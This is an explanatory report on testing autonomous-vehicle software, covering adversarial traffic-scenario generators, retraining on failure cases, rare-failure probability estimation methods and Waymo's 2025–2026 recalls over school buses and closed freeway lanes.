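Other systems replaced the hand-written personal goal with a model of how people drive, as STRIVE had already done. In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on Waymo's traffic recordings to predict each vehicle's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Each movement is one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. Twice a second, the attacking car makes whichever of the 20 most probable movements brings it closest to the tested car.

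SaFeR, which appeared in March, also limits the attack to situations the tested car could escape. For each traffic situation *s*, it estimates

*V*(*s*) = min over ways of driving of [ max over time of *h* ]

where *h* is negative while the cars are a safe distance apart and positive when they are too close. The formula takes the worst moment of each way of driving, then picks the way whose worst moment is least bad. If *V* is zero or less, the tested car has some way to avoid the collision. A second network learned to estimate *V* from 300,000 simulated interactions. If a movement would make *V* positive, the attacker avoids it whenever one of the other 19 is acceptable.

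Cui and colleagues tested this on 1,000 recorded scenes. When the tested car repeated its recorded path, SaFeR's attacker hit it in 76.1 percent of cases. When a planner that could react drove the car instead, it avoided a collision in 86.5 percent. Adv-BMT, a competing method that does not limit its attacks in this way, hit the car on its recorded path in 91.5 percent of cases, and the planner avoided a collision in 32.4 percent. Removing the limit from SaFeR lowered the planner's avoidance rate to 52.7 percent.

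Every case the planner solved was avoidable, but an unsolved case may have been impossible, or the planner may have made a mistake. Cui and colleagues infer that most of Adv-BMT's collisions are unavoidable in theory, but these numbers are not enough to show that. The planner solved so many of SaFeR's cases that at most 13.5 percent exposed a failure in it. Someone testing software as good as this planner would get mostly fair cases, but the software would pass most of them.

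*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) targets the cases in between, which are physically avoidable but too hard for the tested program. In the first cut-in example, these were the gaps between 12 and 27 meters. ScenePilot gives each moment two scores. The feasibility score σ, adapted from the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, becomes negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent a collision. The risk score φ estimates how close the tested car is to failing, and comes from a network that learns from the car's crashes.

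Training rewards the attacker for actions that increase risk as long as the feasibility score σ is at least ε now and will be at the next step. Otherwise, it rewards actions that restore feasibility. Averaging feasibility over a whole encounter would let the attacker make up for one impossible moment with many easy ones. However, the score assumes instant reactions, so a crash can count as avoidable even if a careful human would have reacted too late.

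In eight kinds of traffic situation, ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3 percent of runs, compared with 83.1 percent for ChatScene, the next best generator. But the tested drivers were three small learned programs that received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, how fast it was turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. Ruan and colleagues also generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and ran them with other drivers. KING is an earlier generator:

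| Tested driver | Collisions with ScenePilot | Collisions with KING |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (small learned program) | 88% | 96% |
| SAC (small learned program) | 79% | 60% |
| BehaviorAgent (written rules) | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 (small learned program) | 57% | 20% |
| TransFuser (learned, uses raw sensor data) | 16% | 4% |
| AIM-BEV (learned, receives simulator data) | 15% | 0% |
| Autopilot (built into the simulator) | 11% | 9% |

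A generator's collision rate therefore depends heavily on the driver it is tested against. A rate of 16 percent against TransFuser is more relevant to capable software than a rate near 90 percent against a weak driver.

### Attackers with different roles

Unlike CARS, systems that use several attackers at once face Wachi's problem of blame. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), another system from May, assigns roles before the encounter starts. Only one car, the primary attacker, is allowed to hit the tested car. Up to two supporters may block the tested car's escape or put pressure on it from behind.

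Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 1,500 examples. The model chooses the type of collision and gives each car its role, and a separate program proposes 32 paths for each attacker. A filter then rejects paths that leave the road, run a red light or require impossible maneuvers.

Without the language model and the role rules, the same number of attackers succeeded in 93.0 percent of scenes, but more than one attacker hit the tested car in 43.6 percent of scenes. The full system succeeded in 92.6 percent of scenes with no multiple collisions, which the rules forbid. It therefore kept blame clear while lowering the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

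These figures come from cars that repeated recorded paths, so they show only that KG-ASG can hit a car that never reacts. Against a learned driver, it succeeded in 39.0 percent of scenes. Wang and colleagues also tested it against three controllers that could react. If the tested car escaped, the system examined how and tried again, up to five times. For instance, if the car had braked early, the system delayed the danger. The retries raised the success rates from 39–47 percent to 52–55 percent.

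The rules limit what the attackers may do, but they don't ensure that the tested car can escape. This matters more with supporters than with a single attacker, because supporters are there to block escape routes. Even a careful driver might have been unable to avoid some of the successful attacks, so a developer would need to check whether a reference driver could avoid them before looking for a fault in the software.

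### Starting from the crash

An attacking car that starts far from the tested car may have to drive unrealistically to reach it in time. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, September 2026) avoids this by starting with the collision. Its system, COSTER, takes a recorded scene and picks the moment when it predicts that speeds around the tested car will vary most. It then inserts a new car touching the tested car, in a position that a traffic model rates as likely. Another network works backward from that moment to reconstruct how the new car could have got there.

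Adv-BMT also works backward but places the new car at random. Its attackers left the road in 62.3 percent of cases, compared with 10.2 percent for COSTER's. When Kim and Choi kept COSTER's backward model but placed the car at random, the attackers left the road in 51.8 percent of cases. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a believable crash. COSTER could also build a collision from 74.1 percent of recorded scenes, compared with 8.9 percent for CAT, which alters the path of a car already in the scene.

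Every scenario COSTER generates ends in a collision if the tested car follows its recorded path. COSTER generates these difficult scenarios without using the program that a developer wants to test, so the developer still has to run the program on them to find out which ones it fails.

### Does retraining on failures help?

Wachi's controller could not learn, so a developer would have had to rewrite its rules after each failure was found. A learned driver can train on the failure cases, but passing them afterwards is weak evidence of safety because it may have learned only those cases. It has to be tested on situations that were not in its training.

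Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries much as Wachi had, then retrained the driver against them. Their adversary earned 1 point if only the tested car crashed, earned 0.5 if both crashed, and lost 1 if it crashed alone. The retrained driver earned more reward and lasted longer in 100 simulated highway drives, but it faced the same kind of adversary it had trained against.

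Ruan and colleagues kept two of the ten routes in each kind of situation for testing. Before retraining, the driver crashed in 85.4 percent of the test cases, which came from several generators. Practice on ScenePilot's cases reduced this to 7.2 percent, and practice on ChatScene's to 13.4 percent. The improvement clearly carried over to routes the driver had not trained on. However, Ruan and colleagues retrained it separately for each kind of situation and tested it on the same kind, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar dangers.

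Results also varied widely between types of test, which the averages don't show. In lane-change tests, the driver crashed 12.5 percent of the time after practice on ScenePilot's cases and 55 percent after practice on ChatScene's. With obstacles on a straight road, it crashed 20 percent of the time after practice on ScenePilot's cases and 5 percent after ChatScene's. A developer might therefore do better by combining failures from different generators than by using only the generator with the best average.

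Kim and Choi provide the strongest test, because their test scenes were real recordings that the driver had not trained on. They trained drivers on 1,000 scenarios from each source. One test set was a random sample of 200 ordinary scenes, and the other consisted of especially risky ones. SEAL is another system that alters the behavior of existing cars:

| Training scenarios | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, risky scenes | Routes completed, risky scenes |
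|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 17% | 32% | 30% |
| CAT | 18% | 33% | 29% |
| SEAL | 16% | 27% | 35% |
| Adv-BMT | 20% | 38% | 26% |
| COSTER, one attack path per scene | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| COSTER, five attack paths per scene | 15% | 22% | 41% |

Practice on COSTER's scenarios reduced the collision rate in risky scenes from 32 to 22 percent. The version with five paths per scene had more variety to learn from, so the version with one path is the fairer comparison. Its improvement of 8 points is still well above the reported variation of 1 to 3 points. In ordinary scenes, the drop from 17 to 15 percent could be chance.

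The last column shows that the retrained driver completed more routes without crashing or leaving the road. This suggests that it didn't avoid collisions by becoming timid, as the repaired cut-in program did when it braked whenever a neighboring car drifted toward the line.

Training on CAT's collisions made no clear difference, and training on Adv-BMT's may have made the driver worse. This may be because a driver learns little from crashes it cannot avoid or from attackers that behave impossibly, and most of Adv-BMT's attackers left the road. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CAT's attackers left the road less often than SEAL's, yet only SEAL's scenarios helped.

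All these drivers were far from ready for the road. Even the best one in Kim and Choi's comparison crashed in 15 percent of ordinary scenes. The same training may help a commercial system less, because a weak driver has more common mistakes to correct. It could also do harm if a network that already drives well starts driving as if every neighboring car were about to attack.

Failure cases also become outdated as a driver improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore trains the attacker and the driver in turn. The attacker's goal is to reduce the driver's whole reward, which covers progress and comfort as well as safety, so it can also look for failures such as leaving the road. The ideal attacker would choose each path *Y* with a probability proportional to

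*p*(*Y*) × exp(−*J*(*Y*)/τ)

where *p*(*Y*) is how likely the path is in real traffic, *J*(*Y*) is the reward the driver would earn against it, and τ controls how strongly the attacker favors the worst cases. As in adaptive stress testing, the attacker has to balance how likely an event is against how much damage it does. The paper reports that drivers trained by reinforcement learning and motion-planning models both became better at handling rare dangers absent from their training.

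Training both the driving software and the adversarial drivers makes progress harder to measure. If the software crashes as often in the tenth round as in the first, it may have learned nothing, or the adversarial drivers may have improved just as quickly. To tell which happened, developers need a fixed set of test scenes that neither side has trained on.

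## Estimating how often a rare failure would happen

Search programs and adversarial agents can find hundreds of failure cases, but those cases don't show how often the software would fail in traffic. The faulty cut-in program described earlier crashes at every gap between 12 and 27 meters. If one cut-in in 50 has such a gap, the program is unfit for the road, but if only one in 50 million does, other faults probably matter more.

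A release decision depends on comparing the remaining failures with a standard expressed as a rate, such as the human crash rate or an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448. The corresponding quantity in the formal model is the failure probability P, the share of encounters drawn from the model of ordinary traffic, *p*(**x**), that end in failure.

### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate P is to draw *n* encounters at random from *p*(**x**), simulate them and divide the number of failures by *n*. This is called Monte Carlo estimation. Each run counts as 1 with probability P and as 0 otherwise, so the result has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/*n*). Dividing by P gives the relative error ε, which is about 1/√(*n*P) when P is small. The number of runs needed is therefore

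*n* ≈ 1 / (Pε²)

If the failure probability P is one in a million and the tester wants an error of 10 percent, the tester needs 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. If each run simulates 30 seconds of driving in real time, a thousand computers would need about five weeks.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let F(**x**) be 1 if encounter **x** ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q*(**x**) be any other set of probabilities for the encounters. Multiplying and dividing by *q* changes nothing:

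P = Σ *p*(**x**) F(**x**) = Σ *q*(**x**) × [*p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**)] × F(**x**)

The sum on the right is an average over encounters drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore draw encounters from *q* and count each failure as *p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**) instead of 1.

Suppose a program always crashes in two situations and never in any other:

| Encounter | Share of ordinary traffic (*p*) | Share of test runs (*q*) | Weight of each failure |
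|---|---|---|---|
| A tight cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 0.00004 |
| A car emerging from behind a truck | 3 in 100,000 | 25% | 0.00012 |
| Anything else | the rest | 50% | no failures |

The true failure probability is 4 in 100,000. A thousand test runs will include about 250 of each dangerous encounter, and their weights add up to 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00004, the true probability. The random error is about 4 percent, and plain simulation would need about 17 million runs to be as accurate.

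Suppose the tester doesn't know about the problem with trucks. Half the runs are tight cut-ins, and cars emerge from behind trucks only as often as in ordinary traffic. In 97 percent of such experiments, none of the thousand runs includes a truck encounter. The 500 cut-in failures, each with a weight of 0.00002, then give an estimate of 0.00001, a quarter of the true value. The tester will calculate a random error of about 3 percent, slightly smaller than the one for the correct estimate. In the other 3 percent of experiments, a truck encounter usually occurs once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is 25 times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many experiments, though almost every one of them is far off. If *q* leaves out truck encounters entirely, even the average is too low.

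The best possible *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give the exact answer. But a tester would need to know every failure and its probability to construct this *q*, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Long encounters

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports an underestimate of this kind in an experiment with an inverted pendulum, which a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to either side, and falls about once in 51,000 runs. The cross-entropy method, a common way of choosing *q*, produced falls to only one side. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54 percent too low on average and varied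 little between trials.

Long encounters make *q* harder to choose because a run's weight is the product of one factor per time step. Over 200 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to about 190 million, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate. Delecki and colleagues generate each encounter one disturbance at a time, using a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation and returns probabilities for the next disturbance. They train the network until its encounters resemble likely failures. For the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, the network learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller pulled up, which delayed the maneuver.

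These are the average errors, in either direction, after 50,000 runs:

| System | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

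Delecki and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from ten million plain runs of each system. By the formula above, those estimates are uncertain by 4 to 7 percent, so this experiment could not have shown a much better result for the pendulum. The method is meant for much rarer failures, where it is hard to check. For a failure that occurs once in a billion runs, a reference value with a 10 percent error would take 100 billion plain runs.

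### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting, which He and colleagues list alongside importance sampling as a way to reduce the number of runs, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, six stages that each have a probability of 0.1 together have a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Splitting doesn't require the tester to choose *q*.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 encounters and finds that in 100 of them another car came within 20 meters. The simulator restarts each of those 100 ten times from the moment the car crossed the 20-meter mark, with new random behavior by the other drivers each time. The closest 100 of the new runs set the next mark, perhaps at 12 meters, and the process repeats. If a tenth of the runs in the sixth stage end in a collision, the estimated chance of a collision in an encounter is one in a million, after only 6,000 runs.

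Each stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error, so six stages give a relative error of about 23 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. The real error is somewhat larger, because copies of the same encounter start the same way and tend to have similar outcomes.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save its state and restart from it, and the distance between the cars must be a good guide to danger. Splitting can also miss a whole kind of failure. If most collisions involve a car hidden behind a truck, and none of the 100 encounters that survive the first stage includes a hidden car, the later stages are unlikely to produce one. The estimate will then be too low, as it was with the poor *q*.

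### Dense reinforcement learning

The best-known use of importance sampling for driving is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set how often the surrounding cars should do something dangerous.

Each background car picks a lane change or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration ten times a second, with probabilities taken from recordings of real drivers. At a dangerous moment, a formula identifies the car and the maneuver most likely to cause a crash. The network sets only the probability that this car makes this maneuver, and every other car keeps driving normally. Suppose real drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises the probability to 0.2. If the car cuts in, the weight of the run is multiplied by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If it doesn't,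 the weight is multiplied by about 1.25. At all other moments the factor is 1, which limits how much the weight varies, even over a long drive.

Because of the curse of rarity, described earlier, a network learns very little from ordinary driving, so Feng and colleagues train it only on critical moments, when another car's choice could change the chance of a crash within about a second. They delete the rest and join the critical moments as if each directly followed the last. They tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for each crash. This removed 80.5 percent of encounters completely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. The same learning algorithm made no progress on the full data but learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7 percent.

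Training can also produce a poor *q*. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the network on encounters generated with its own current settings. Crashes became more common during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They explain that such a network can learn to leave out crashes that are difficult to evaluate, because it is rewarded for steady estimates. They solved the problem by generating the training encounters with a fixed rule that has the chosen car make the dangerous maneuver 1 percent of the time.

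These are the numbers of tests needed for an estimate within 30 percent of the true value, with 90 percent confidence:

| Test | Plain testing | With the trained network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
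| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The speed-up of about a thousandfold in simulation is well supported. At this level of precision, plain Monte Carlo testing needs (1.645/0.3)²/P tests, or about 30/P. The crash probability in the 400-meter test was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, which gives the 190 million tests in the table. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests of this case, and the results agreed with the network's within the experiment's precision. The network made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

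The figures from the test tracks are harder to interpret. The car was a real Lincoln running Autoware, surrounded by virtual cars. Feng and colleagues used simplified models of the other drivers, because the full models would have required around 10,000 laps. Nobody could check the result directly, because that would have taken 25 million laps. The car also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

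The University of Michigan's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, gives a factor of one thousand in the headline and a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles in the text. These figures don't match, because a factor of one thousand is a 99.9 percent reduction, while 99.99 percent is a factor of 10,000. The reductions in the highway and roundabout simulations were between 99.89 and 99.96 percent. These figures exclude the simulations used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the trained network worked about as well on a second simulated car without retraining, so developers could use one trained network for many tests.

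The formula that picks dangerous moments needs a model of how the tested car will respond, and a bad model can make the estimate wrong. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues, including Feng, tested a simulated car in overtaking maneuvers but chose the dangerous moments with a model of a more cautious car. The cautious car stays safe in some situations where the tested car crashes, so the tests rarely included those situations and the estimate never reached the true crash rate. Combining three different models fixed this and gave a speed-up of 27 to 36 times. Adjusting the combination to suit each tested car raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46 times. Yang and colleagues used an earlier, hand-designed way of choosing the probabilities, so this isn't a failed replication of the *Nature* result, but it shows that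 a developer can't assume a thousandfold speed-up in every setting.

### Learning where the failures are

When each simulation is slow, a tester can use a few hundred runs to learn where failures occur and then calculate their total probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model also used in Bayesian optimization. In each round they run three tests. One explores a likely situation where the model is uncertain, another refines the predicted boundary between success and failure, and a third samples the predicted failure region. Finally, they evaluate the statistical model, which is fast to run, at 250,000 points and add up the probabilities of the points where it predicts failure.

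One test of the method used a neural network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft is landing. The runs varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and a run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. After 999 runs, 571 of them failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent. Plain simulation would have found about six failures in 999 runs, leaving an error of about 40 percent in the estimate. The true failure probability for the runway detector is unknown, but the method's error was below 1 percent on three artificial problems with known answers.

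The runway problem had only two variables. With six, an equally fine grid would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, so the final calculation would need a different method. Companies are nevertheless adopting similar ideas. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the classification company DNV, describes using a Gaussian process to locate rare failures. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, combines the search for new failures with an estimate of their rate, using real driving data.

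### Predicting failures of learned systems

Developers of a learned agent usually have copies of it from earlier in training, when it failed more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the failures of these earlier versions and used it to choose starting situations for testing the finished agent. Suppose the 1 percent of situations that the predictor rates most dangerous contain 90 percent of the finished agent's failures. The agent will then fail 90 times as often in those situations as in randomly chosen ones, and importance sampling corrects the estimated failure rate for this selection. In simulated driving and in control of a simulated humanoid, the method found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The finished agent may still fail in ways that the earlier versions never did, so some tests have to cover situations that the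 predictor rates as safe. Delecki and colleagues add that methods of this kind typically handle only a small set of input parameters.

Language models have this problem on a larger scale. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100 million, it will almost certainly pass a test of 10,000 requests, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce such an answer about once a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model will give the unwanted response to each test request. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as they test more requests, and extend that trend to larger numbers of requests.

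Suppose the highest probability of the behavior is 10⁻⁹ among 100 requests, 10⁻⁶ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in requests brings the exponent about a third closer to zero. If this continues, the highest probability among a million requests will be about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 percent, and a developer should expect to see the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

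Forecasts of this kind rest on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. He et al. describe a version for traffic that uses the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A time of zero or less means a crash, so a tester can fit a curve to the shortest times among safe encounters and extend it to zero. But they warn that the theory's assumptions may not hold in most practical cases. The curve is also of little use for predicting crashes that don't follow near misses. For example, a car that fails to detect a certain kind of trailer may hit one without ever having come close to another vehicle before.

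### Is the model of ordinary traffic right?

At best, importance sampling and splitting give the same answer that plain simulation would give with the same model *p*(**x**), but sooner. If that model is wrong about rare events, their answer will be wrong too.

Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate depends largely on the model they chose. They assumed that angles of descent follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under that curve, a detector that failed only above 5 degrees would fail on about one approach in 32,000. With a standard deviation of 0.6, it would fail on about one in 2,300. A few hundred recorded approaches could distinguish the two curves, but real approaches may not follow a bell curve that far from the average. Measuring how often they exceed 5 degrees would take many more recordings, because the Monte Carlo formula applies to real landings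 as well as simulated ones. If such approaches occur once in 32,000 landings, measuring that share to within 10 percent takes about 3 million landings.

A traffic model can reduce the data needed by estimating the probability of rare events from those of more common ones. Suppose a crash requires three drivers each to do something that happens once in 1,000 encounters. Estimating each probability to within 10 percent takes about 100,000 encounters. If the actions are independent, multiplying the three estimates gives a crash probability of one in a billion, with an error of about 17 percent. But drivers' actions are not independent. If one driver's action raises the next driver's probability from one in 1,000 to one in 50, an estimate that assumes independence is 20 times too low. Feng and colleagues drew their probabilities from two large sets of recorded driving. Their model covers the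 movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but they leave weather and other conditions to future work.

Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* in which Chen Qian, Feng Guo and colleagues at the university chose test cases from recorded driving. They took about 300,000 segments, covering 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles of ordinary driving. They then selected a small set of test cases, weighting dangerous situations differently from everyday ones, so that a developer could compare an automated car with the average human in the same situations. Guo points out that companies choose safe places for their first deployments, which can make their early records look too good.

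Recordings preserve how real drivers react to each other, but they contain few extreme events. At the human crash rate given earlier, 33 million miles would include about 63 reported crashes, and 31,000 randomly chosen miles would include 0.06. Weighting can make the best use of the dangerous moments in the database, but it can't add any that weren't recorded.

He and colleagues propose including these uncertainties in the safety claim itself. A developer would choose a threshold θ, such as the 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour used for aircraft, and prove that

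simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + traffic error < θ

The system error arises because the simulated vehicle differs from the real one, and the traffic error because *p*(**x**) differs from real traffic. If the threshold is 10 failures per 10 million encounters, and simulation gives 4 with a sampling error of 1, the other two errors must add up to less than 5. More simulation reduces only the sampling error. He and colleagues also suggest proving mathematically that some scenarios are safe and sampling only the rest, but by their own calculation this too leaves the system and traffic errors unchanged. They propose ways to estimate the traffic error, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure with so many variables. Until someone can quantify it, a developer can't show that the inequality holds.

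The traffic model is still worth improving, because both the model and the recordings of how people drive remain useful after a software update. Competing companies could also share the recordings.

A tester can also check how much the estimate depends on the model *p* without running new simulations, because changing *p* changes only the weights *p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**). In the earlier example, if tight cut-ins are three times as common as the tester assumed, their contribution rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000, and the failure probability rises from 4 to 6 in 100,000. Repeating this for every doubtful assumption shows which ones need better data. This check can't reveal the effect of a condition that none of the runs included, such as snow.

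## Failures that testing missed and the road revealed

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. They also kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated its software to prevent this. American companies have to explain safety recalls to the regulator NHTSA in writing, so both cases are unusually well documented.

### How Waymo tests its software

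Waymo expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It also relies heavily on simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes one part of this work. The team collects situations in which another road user does something that calls for urgent braking or swerving, and runs the driving software on them in simulation. They then compare the software's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger.

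In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates camera and laser-sensor data for simulated drives. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Waymo's example scenes included a tornado and a flooded suburban street.

That spring, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they could drive onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, by April 20 it had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim measure, but a permanent remedy was still in development. A simulator that can generate a flood only helps if someone thinks to test whether the car will enter the water, and if the simulated water produces sensor readings like those from real water.

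### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo drove on California freeways for years before offering the public rides on them in November 2025. The first entries that led to a recall came five months later. The April and May entries below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and submitted. The later ones come from Waymo's November filing, as summarized in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

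| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Began reviewing it on April 20 |
| April 19 | 5 | The same | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
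| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped driving on freeways |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo first filed it with NHTSA on June 17, describing a future remedy only in general terms. In a July 2 amendment, Waymo reported that it had begun updating the cars on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates on June 29. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when the car might be in a construction zone.

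The three November 9 entries were on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11 but didn't announce the ban until November 17. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else.

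On November 19, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars. It is still working on a remedy and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Before they can return to freeways in California, Waymo will have to show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

These failures were rare per mile. At the pace of 50 million miles a quarter given earlier, the fleet drove about 22 million miles between October 1 and November 9, or about 2 million for each of the 11 entries. At that rate, one of California's 50,000-mile test phases would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of including an entry. If a fifth of the fleet's miles were on freeways, 50,000 miles of freeway testing would have had about a 12 percent chance of including one.

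Even these figures are too high, because the entries came in clusters. Fifteen of the 24 happened on three days, when several cars with the same software met similar closures. A test car driving on another day or another freeway would have missed them. Because its cars share software, a large fleet can also repeat a failure several times before anyone stops it, and a staged release is meant to limit this.

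### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars would stop or begin to stop for these buses, then drive on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 cars.

Waymo's software had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version, dated August 20, sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Two parts of the program that may each have worked reasonably well on their own combined to cause the failure.

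This version reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, and the first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often. The company wrote and validated a fix, then installed it on every car between November 5 and 17. By the time it filed the recall on December 10, it knew of 12 citations, and none of the cars had hit anyone.

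After the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives the date as November 9, when the agency announced the query, but the agency's own document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), gives November 6. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when the fix was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

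The fix did not necessarily make things worse. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and NHTSA has had almost a year since then to collect reports, so the rate of incidents may have fallen. Waymo reports no school bus citations since March, which is encouraging, but school buses run much less in summer and a car can pass one without getting a ticket. The later incidents show that the fix did not remove every cause, and NHTSA has not yet determined the remaining causes.

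### Failures that are not collisions

None of the 24 freeway entries led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* for the spring cases and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) for the autumn ones. Most of the search methods described earlier look for collisions or cars coming too close to each other, so they could have missed all 24.

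A recent testing framework shows how this can happen. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, ranks simulated scenarios by a risk score:

*S* = β₁*S*(time to collision) + β₂*S*(distance) + β₃*S*(lane departure) + β₄*S*(jerk) + β₅*S*(collision)

Each *S* on the right measures one kind of danger, and the βs are weights. Jerk is a sudden change in acceleration. A car driving smoothly down the middle of an empty closed lane scores close to zero, unless the simulator counts the cones as obstacles. It stays in its lane, doesn't brake sharply, and has no other vehicle near it. The framework prioritizes high-scoring scenarios, so a tester would probably never look at this one. Liu mentions breaking traffic rules as a danger to test for, but the formula has no term for it.

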